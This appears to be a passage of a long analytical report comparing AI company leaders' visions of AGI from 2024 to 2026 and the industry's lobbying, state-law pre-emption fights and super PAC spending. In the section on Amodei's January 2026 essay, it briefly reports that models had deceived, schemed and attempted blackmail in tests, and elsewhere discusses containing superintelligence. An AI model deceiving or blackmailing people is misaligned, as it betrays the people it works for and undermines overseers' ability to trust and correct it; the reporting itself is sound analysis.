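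Mathematics is a tiny part of the economy and has unusually few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, nobody has to rebuild a factory, and a mistake injures no one. The proofs show that AI can do original intellectual work at the highest level, but they are weak evidence about how soon it will reorganise hospitals or building sites.

The productivity figure supports Altman's modest claim at DealBook that not much might change in the first couple of years. It similarly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expected a slow start, so it is not yet evidence for one view over the other. It also stops at the end of September, before the November proofs. And it compares this year's output with last year's, rather than with a 2026 in which AI had not improved. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1%, AI has already had a large effect.

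Output per hour also doesn't measure most of what people fear or hope for from AGI. A country could have 2.1% growth while a few companies gained a great deal of power, its infrastructure became much easier to attack, or young people found it harder to start a career. Statistics probably can't settle whether the most important parts of life have stayed the same.

Anthropic's estimate is harder to reconcile with the claim that AGI will change little. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months happened inside one company and barely affected national output, but it concerns AI-led research, the process that Altman said would make the rate of progress "quite different". If such research speeds up the next generations of models, productivity statistics will show this only after businesses have started using those models. Altman's "And then maybe a lot changes" would look right if growth climbed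 well above its long-run average within a few years. If growth stayed near 2% into the 2030s while AI went on solving famous problems, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better explanation, and Altman would have been wrong mainly about the enormous changes he kept promising alongside the small ones.

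## What the other companies promised, 2024 to early 2026

While Sam Altman was saying that AGI would change less than people expected, the leaders of rival companies were promising cures for most diseases, a personal superintelligence for everybody and a world in which nobody has to work. They disagreed about how this better future would come about and who would be in charge of it.

| Company and speaker | How much changes, and how fast | Who benefits | Who decides | What could go wrong |
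|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Everyone, if rich countries make the effort to share | A coalition of democracies, working closely with companies | Autocracy, rogue AI, weapons, lost jobs, extreme wealth |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Perhaps all disease cured in about a decade | Everyone, if politics shares the gains fairly | Governments and scientists, ideally across borders | Misuse, loss of control, a race that sacrifices safety |
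| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight", with the years to 2030 decisive | People with their own AI assistant | Each user | AI that replaces people under central direction |
| Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman | Expert medical AI in a few years, cheap clean energy before 2040 | Patients, students and workers | People, with AI always subordinate | A superintelligence nobody can contain |
| xAI, Elon Musk | Work optional in 10 to 20 years | Everyone, through robots that make goods cheap | Musk has not said | AI that destroys humanity |

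### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the most detailed of these accounts. It begins with his reasons for usually avoiding the subject of AI's benefits. He thought markets would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did, so his efforts counted for more there. He also thought that a company praising its own technology sounds like a propagandist, and that spending too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what you already own, is bad for the soul. He disliked AI leaders who spoke like prophets, and he thought talk of space travel and uploaded minds made the subject seem unreal.

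He wrote the essay anyway because he believed that people needed hope as well as fear. Anthropic also needed capital, and a hopeful essay may have helped it raise money, even though the essay announced no product. Amazon invested another $4 billion in the company the following month.

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do at a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This definition is far more demanding than Altman's later description of AGI as human-level work in many fields. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

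He did not expect it to transform the world overnight, because progress needs more than intelligence. An air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, and a smarter scientist can't change that. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Regulations and habits also slow progress, sometimes for good reason, and nobody can change the laws of physics.

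His figure for biology is an estimate of how much these limits matter. He thought more than half of the progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

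Amodei doubted that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. Suppose a project takes ten years, and scientists spend two of them waiting for animals to age or patients to respond. If AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take two years, only five times faster than before. It could be ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

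He answered that a country of geniuses could run many projects at once. That would produce more discoveries, but it would not shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Research on ageing has some of the longest waits, and his boldest prediction was in that field, that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years. He conceded in a footnote that it might not be possible to confirm this within the decade.

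He worried less about clinical trials. They are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can be quick, as with the mRNA Covid vaccines, which took nine months.

Amodei was less sure that the gains would reach poor countries, and wrote that it would be a terrible moral failure if they did not. In his "dream scenario", the developing world would grow by 20% a year, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is about $13,000, so the region would need slightly more than ten years, and longer if its population grew.

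He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would also make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. None of his rivals gave such a definite answer about who should decide. His answer is also convenient for an American AI company, because the coalition would need companies like Anthropic to move fast.

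He admitted that he had no clear answer about work. He thought people would stay useful for a while by doing what AI could not, but he expected that the economy would eventually have to be organised differently, and he suspected that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the change.

### The warning of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI and asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses with those abilities suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. They might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth, and such rapid change might be destabilising in unforeseen ways.

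Amodei disagreed with pessimists as well as with people who saw no danger. The pessimists argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power everywhere. Amodei thought they were treating a vague argument as a proof. In his experience, models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one fixed goal. But developers had already seen models deceive, scheme and attempt blackmail in tests. He thought a capable system with a strange enough personality could be catastrophic even if it never set out to gain power.

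Amodei had said in 2024 that Anthropic would go on talking mostly about risks, so he had not simply swung from hope to alarm. But he did change his emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine. By 2026 he wrote that this loop had already started and that AI might build its own successor without human help in one to two years. New evidence is a good explanation for the change, because he could watch the loop operating at Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products. He had also become gloomier about jobs, and expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level office work within one to five years.

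Amodei also worried about personal fortunes. He put Musk's at roughly $700 billion. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of American GDP, which would be around $600 billion today. Amodei could imagine AI and chip companies together earning $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, a warning that an investor could read as a reason to buy shares.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's remedies were more worth reading than his warnings. Amodei supported progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and said all Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He asked for limited regulation until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger.

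Quartz described the essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei himself supplied some evidence for that view when he wrote that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it argued for AI regulation against the government's wishes. He meant that companies need not fear speaking up, but it also means that speaking up had cost Anthropic little so far, which makes speaking up a weak signal of conviction. A tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic something, but Amodei also said he would not support badly designed taxes, which leaves him free to oppose almost any actual bill.

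### Hassabis and radical abundance

Hassabis had the strongest scientific record of the five. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had worked on that problem for 50 years. Amodei ended his 2024 essay by thanking the prize's winners "for showing us all the way".

In April 2025 Hassabis told 60 Minutes that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut that to months or even weeks. By Amodei's reasoning, design is the easier part to speed up, because researchers must still find out whether the drug helps patients, which takes years for diseases that progress slowly. Hassabis's forecast was at least as bold as Amodei's, but he did not offer a comparable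 account of the bottlenecks.

Hassabis called the wider result "radical abundance". He told Steven Levy of Wired in June 2025 that AI would help to develop fusion power and better batteries, which would make energy very cheap. Cheap energy would then solve other shortages. For example, countries could get all the fresh water they needed from the sea, because the main obstacle to desalination is the energy it uses. Levy objected that rich countries already had abundance and did not share it fairly, and Hassabis agreed that people had been bad at cooperating. Two months later he told the Guardian that fair distribution was more of a political question.

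In the same Guardian interview, Hassabis said the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. That would be a hundred times as much change each year, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast that life would go on mostly as before. Hassabis also said he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more work like AlphaFold, but Google hurried out products to compete with ChatGPT.

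### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that would help them reach their own goals, have adventures and be better friends. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

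No major rival described its aim that way, though Altman had proposed something like a dole in 2021. Zuckerberg's alternative also doesn't explain how people would earn an income. If superintelligence can do a person's job, a personal copy of it does not obviously give that person anything to sell, since everybody else has one too. He relied instead on history, writing that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago and that technology freed them for other pursuits. Six months later Amodei used almost the same figure but came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Mowshowitz had made much the same argument in his reply to Altman.

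Zuckerberg says "people" should decide, but Meta would still design the assistant and choose what it may do. He also stopped promising to give the technology away. In July 2024 he argued that freely available models were best for the world, and noted that releasing them didn't hurt Meta because it didn't sell access to models. In the 2025 letter he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to move away from open releases.

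The letter mentions only safety, and that may have been the reason, since Zuckerberg also reported the first glimpses of Meta's systems improving themselves. But giving models away had also become more expensive. The Indian outlet Madhyamam reported that Meta expected total expenses of $114 billion to $118 billion in 2025 as it spent more on AI, and anything it released would have been free for its competitors to use.

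### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft could hardly have announced a vision of superintelligence before October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. The two companies renegotiated the deal that October, and on 6 November Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team.

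In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) said that Microsoft would build systems for particular problems, limit their autonomy and keep them under human control. His main example was medicine, where Microsoft's MAI-DxO had solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, against about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference material. MAI-DxO also coordinates general-purpose models, and it got its best score with one of OpenAI's, so it is an awkward example of how specialised systems could replace general ones. The AI companion that Suleyman promised everyone, to help them learn, work and cope with stress, sounds general-purpose too.

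He was unusually frank about the danger, writing that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. But he also promised an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". The limits on its scope and autonomy are supposed to resolve that contradiction, though he acknowledged that developers who accept fewer limits may move faster.

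*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Keeping this promise would lose Microsoft sales if it ever held back a model that its customers could get from another company. Suleyman rejected talk of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race. Suleyman ended his essay by inviting talented people to apply for jobs.

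### Musk and optional work

At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He said people might still work for pleasure, as some grow vegetables they could buy. He also predicted that robots would end poverty and that money would eventually stop mattering, although electricity and raw materials would remain limited. He had earlier called the result a "universal high income".

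Like Altman's 2021 promise of cheap houses, Musk's forecast is limited by land, which machines can't make more of. Whoever owned the robots would also decide, at first, who received what the robots made. A high income for everyone therefore needs either very widespread ownership or a government that taxes the owners, and Musk did not explain which he expected. His forecast also depends on AI not destroying humanity, and he has put the chance that it does at 10% to 20%.

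### Visions and products

Meta's vision fits its business most closely. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software, which Microsoft and Google sell, and more time "creating and connecting", which is what Meta's apps are for. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. Meta sells such glasses, and Madhyamam reported that their sales more than tripled in the first half of 2025. Zuckerberg's letter did not mention advertising, but nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from it, and an assistant that "knows us deeply" would have a lot of information about what its user might buy.

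Suleyman promised AI that would support human roles rather than remove them. Microsoft charges businesses per user for its workplace Copilot, so it earns more if its customers keep their employees. Amodei described AI that works like a tireless remote employee, taking on a task and returning days later with the result. This resembles the coding and business agents that Anthropic sells, so his 2026 warning that such systems could do most office work also described what a buyer might want from them.

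Other promises fit the companies' businesses poorly. Amodei gave a long section to countries where people live on $2,000 a year, though there is little money in curing their diseases. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, which has nothing to do with fusion or desalination, although it set up Isomorphic Labs, a sister company to DeepMind, to design drugs with AI. Musk's vision is odd for xAI, whose main product is a chatbot, but it suits Tesla, his car company, which is developing a humanoid robot. Two weeks before his prediction about work, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him shares worth about $1 trillion if the company meets targets that include delivering a million robots.

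People also choose businesses that match what they already believe, so a close fit does not prove that the business produced the belief. Hassabis wanted to use AI to solve other problems when he founded DeepMind in 2010, more than a decade before Isomorphic existed. Musk said in 2016 that automation would probably lead to a universal basic income, five years before Tesla announced a robot. Suleyman argued for containing AI in a 2023 book and was building an AI companion at a start-up before Microsoft hired him. Microsoft may have hired him because his views suited the company.

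Meta, by contrast, had sold advertising for well over a decade and smart glasses for several years before Zuckerberg described a superintelligence that needed both. He may believe everything he said, but because his vision came after the products and fits them so well, it is weaker evidence of independent conviction than Hassabis's.

The promise to cure disease reveals the least about a company's motives, because almost everybody likes it and both a sincere scientist and a cynical publicist would put it first. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else.

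### What Anthropic's staff expect

Staff at Anthropic seem to share the company's high expectations of AI, which suggests that its vision is not only a sales pitch. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

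The two surveys differed in ways that affect the comparison. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full paper, reports that 1,334 employees answered an internal company poll, while the 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel that people volunteer to join. The public could answer "don't know"; employees could skip a question but did not have that option. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the researchers repeated the public survey in September, the figure rose from 39% to 44%, so opinion was moving quickly.

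Even so, a gap of about 50 points is too large for these differences to explain, and it is good evidence that Anthropic's public forecasts resemble what its employees believe. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied American growth of 17.1% in 2030, against 5.4% for the median adult. Amodei had written in January that the economy could grow by 10% to 20% a year. Among employees, as among the public, those who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment, so the staff did not take the most comfortable view of their own work.

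But employees may have read Amodei's essays, and they knew who was asking. Many own shares that will be worth more if the forecasts come true. Employees who didn't answer the poll may have been less enthusiastic. The survey also doesn't show what any one executive believes.

Selection could explain the whole gap, since people who expect AI to transform science have more reason to apply to Anthropic. Experience could also explain it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less.

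Anthropic could tell the two explanations apart by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If they arrived as optimistic as their colleagues, selection would be the main cause, and the 91% would be better evidence about Anthropic's hiring than about AI. If their expectations rose only after months of working with the agents, outsiders would have more reason to take the forecast seriously.

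## Winning over Washington, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had told companies to safety-test their models before releasing them. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan the same month. Companies that had promised cures and abundance now had to describe their plans to officials who wanted to speed up development and beat China in AI.

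AI companies wanted a lot from the federal government: electricity and building permits for data centres, relief from state laws, export and copyright rules that suited them, and government contracts. Anthropic later needed protection from officials who had turned against it.

Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by then. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a programme to build power lines as ambitious as the 1956 highways act, and zones where new power plants could skip some environmental reviews.

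On contracts, OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. It also offered to build custom models trained on classified data. Anthropic wanted officials to find every task in which a federal employee handles text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.

OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted work. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called this argument absurd. It added that OpenAI and Meta were using the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed the American industry in January, to justify policies they already wanted.

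### Humanity's future becomes America's

OpenAI promised in its Charter to benefit all of humanity, but in its submission to the Trump administration it promised "democratic AI" that would prevail over the AI of the Chinese Communist Party. It proposed sorting countries into three tiers and prohibiting the lowest tier, China and a few aligned countries, from using democratic AI systems. It described the rest of the world as its "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales planning. The ban would cover about 18% of the world's people in China alone, though OpenAI could reply that a Chinese victory would be worse for everyone, including them.

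OpenAI listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, arguing that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true, but state laws cannot explain why the American lead had narrowed by the time DeepSeek released R1, because California had no safety law for frontier models in force then.

Meta adapted the argument to its own business. It told the administration that freely downloadable models were essential to beating China, and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

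The companies were using this language before Trump returned to office. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) opened Meta's Llama models to American national security agencies in November 2024, and Amodei had called for a coalition of democracies a month earlier. The change of government does more to explain why the companies stopped emphasising safety. Platformer counted one use of the word "safety" in OpenAI's submission, one in Google's and none in Meta's. OpenAI in fact used it three times, but this hardly weakens the point, because one use was in the name of an institute and the other two were about representing American companies' interests abroad.

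### The submissions compared

The companies shared a patriotic message but asked for quite different things, as Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Much of the disagreement was about pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. They also disagreed about the "diffusion rule", a Biden policy that limited exports of advanced chips according to the destination country's tier.

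| Company | State laws | Export controls | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state rules on frontier model security for companies that join a federal programme | Keep the tiers, but move more countries into the top one and drop its limits on computing power | Voluntary, through one federal office |
| Anthropic | No request to override them | Tighten them, starting with a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical national security risks |
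| Google | Override state laws on frontier models | Loosen rules that burden American cloud companies | Voluntary, with one government's test accepted everywhere |
| Meta | Lobbying to block state AI rules by August 2025 | None on open models | Did not use the word "safety" |

OpenAI proposed that companies let federal experts examine their models in return for protection from liability and from state legislation such as California's SB 1047. Lehane said the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal (2025), because federal review would be much better. He had a point, since federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons that California lacks. But state laws are mandatory, and OpenAI described the federal programme that would replace them as "purely voluntary and optional".

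In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked for pre-emption without offering the exchange OpenAI proposed. It also said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

Only Anthropic considered making tests mandatory, and then only if the government first found evidence that they were needed. It presented the danger as a matter of national security, an approach Platformer compared to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Anthropic reported that Claude had become better at some tasks involved in making biological weapons and that R1 would answer most questions about them.

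Each company's position on exports suited its business. Google sells cloud computing abroad, OpenAI was about to offer other countries help with data centres, and Meta gave its models away. Anthropic sold no chips, so stricter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors with little direct harm to its own business. But it had to defend an unpopular policy. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that Anthropic supported the diffusion rule, that Nvidia opposed it, and that Trump planned to replace it. Anthropic's position was also consistent with what Amodei had said publicly in 2024, that democracies should keep advanced chips from their adversaries.

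Trump published the plan in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it was about "putting our country first", according to *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for data centres and safety testing and said many of its recommendations matched Anthropic's own, but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In September the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, made Meta's Llama easier for every federal agency to use (GSA, 2025).

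### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, two years after asking senators to license the most powerful models. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, summarised Altman's answer to Cruz as opposition to making developers vet their own systems. But Cruz had asked about government approval, and described it in terms few witnesses would have endorsed. Altman's answer to a more neutral question is better evidence of his position. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft,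 the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He also agreed that regulation should depend on risk, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Altman's written testimony makes it harder to explain why he stopped asking for licences. In 2023 he had said that licences were for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the committee that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term. By his own earlier reasoning, the time for licences was close. He might have become less worried after two years of releasing models without catastrophe. The new government's hostility to such rules explains the change at least as well, and it also fits his written statement that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an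 authoritarian one.

Sam Altman told the senators that AGI would be the most powerful tool ever created. Five months earlier, he had told business leaders in New York that it would matter much less than most people thought. Both claims can be true if the effects arrive slowly, but he made to each audience the one that suited the occasion.

In September 2026, Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it," and he thought such reviews would matter more as models improved. The arrangement was close to what OpenAI had proposed in March 2025. The White House did not plan to publish its review framework, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the reviews were.

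### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the companies' most immediate problem was state legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Anthropic criticised an early draft, but after amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill.

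The legislature tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency bill that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it. During the campaign for the bill, Platformer recounted, OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy to a supporter's home with a subpoena. OpenAI was trying to find out whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits that opposed the company. Musk was suing OpenAI, so it had a legal reason to ask, but the subpoena also put pressure on someone who was lobbying for the bill.

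House Republicans put a moratorium in their 2025 budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This went well beyond the frontier security rules that OpenAI had named in March, and could have covered software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. It would also have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the market-analysis site AllMind, which counted 145 state AI laws enacted that year.

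In August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A second attempt in Congress failed. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) described as an attempt to pre-empt them. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that only Congress could pre-empt state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was considering whether it could override state laws itself, and 24 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

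There is a decent argument for a single national law. People can use a model across state borders once it is released, and complying with 50 sets of rules would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. The argument is much weaker if no national law is ready to replace the state ones, and none was ready throughout 2025.

OpenAI's conduct in Illinois also suggests that it did not object to state laws as such. In 2026 it backed a bill there to protect developers from liability when people use their models to cause serious harm, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally". In an ordinary negligence case, victims can win by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under the Illinois bill, they would have to show something worse, such as that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

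### The super PACs

After Congress twice refused to override the states, the industry had reason to want different members elected, and it was already raising money for elections. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million super PAC network called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back.

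| Network | Aim | Known money | Main committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman among the other large donors | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic to a linked nonprofit; $1 million from Amodei | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
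| Meta | Friendly state politicians | At least $65 million set aside | Forge the Future (Texas), Making Our Tomorrow (Illinois), American Tech Excellence, META California |

NOTUS reported that Leading the Future, its affiliates and allied nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies. The threat of such spending can work even when a group spends little, because a legislator who has seen a colleague lose may drop a bill. Meta seems to have relied on that threat. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, found that by June 2026 Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, while two of them held $65 million.

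In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", as WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) noted that Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, and a gift for a group's other work can free its remaining funds for campaigning.

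The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. Fortune (2026) put the spending at $19 million for him and $8 million against him; other counts, which cover fewer groups, are lower. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

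After that the industry avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Donors may also have preferred safe seats because a near-certain winner will be in office and may remember their support. A high success rate in such seats is weak evidence of whether the money changed any votes.

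AI super PACs lost their biggest bet on a competitive general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans that either side supported in the closest races lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress, so the party's general success explains at least some of those defeats.

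Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His own company's president was one of the largest donors.

### What Lehane told candidates to say

Many of the super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI. NBC News found that they covered immigration enforcement, Trump and health care instead. In *How to Win as an AI Populist*, Lehane suggested what candidates in the 2026 elections could say about AI. He wrote in a personal capacity, but OpenAI published the essay in its newsletter.

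Lehane advised candidates to reject both "accelerationists", who promise cheap goods, powerful robots and optional work, and "doomer elites", who predict that AI will wipe out 20% of jobs and want a small group to control it. Both descriptions resembled OpenAI's competitors, since Musk had predicted optional work and Amodei had warned of 20% unemployment. But Altman had also predicted self-building robots and signed a statement about extinction. In a 2026 memo to staff that Platformer quoted, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, similarly accused Anthropic of relying on fear and wanting "a small group of elites" to control AI.

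Lehane's "third path" was to spread AI widely and help ordinary people profit from it. He offered candidates a stump speech and six ideas:

- Guarantee every American a basic level of access to AI before 2030, and teach people to use it.
- Aim for a "participation economy" in which families can earn $147,000, roughly what he thought a secure middle-class life costs.
- Create a new type of company in which the public owns about a third.
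- Give parents control through age checks, time limits and a ban on companion bots for children.
- Build data centres that lower electricity bills and create union jobs.
- Change health laws so that families can use AI for medical help.

Some of this would redistribute wealth. Public ownership of a third of an AI company would cost its other shareholders a great deal. But Lehane's example was OpenAI, which had allocated about 30% of its business to a foundation, so the idea would cost its rivals more than it would cost OpenAI. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had predicted that large companies would ask for laws requiring what they already did. Guaranteed access would also bring AI companies more users, possibly at public expense. Lehane put his child-safety rules inside "a single national overall AI safety standard", which would presumably replace the state laws that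 OpenAI had been fighting.

He put beating China first among the three "realities" that he said candidates had to address, but he moved quickly to wages, children and the cost of living. OpenAI had led with China when it wrote to the White House. The two messages are compatible, but the difference in emphasis is what we would expect if each was tailored to its audience.

### Anthropic as a test case

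In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Such a strategy could work for a company that already follows the rules it asks for. Anthropic first published a safety framework in 2023, so it already did most of what California's SB 53 required.

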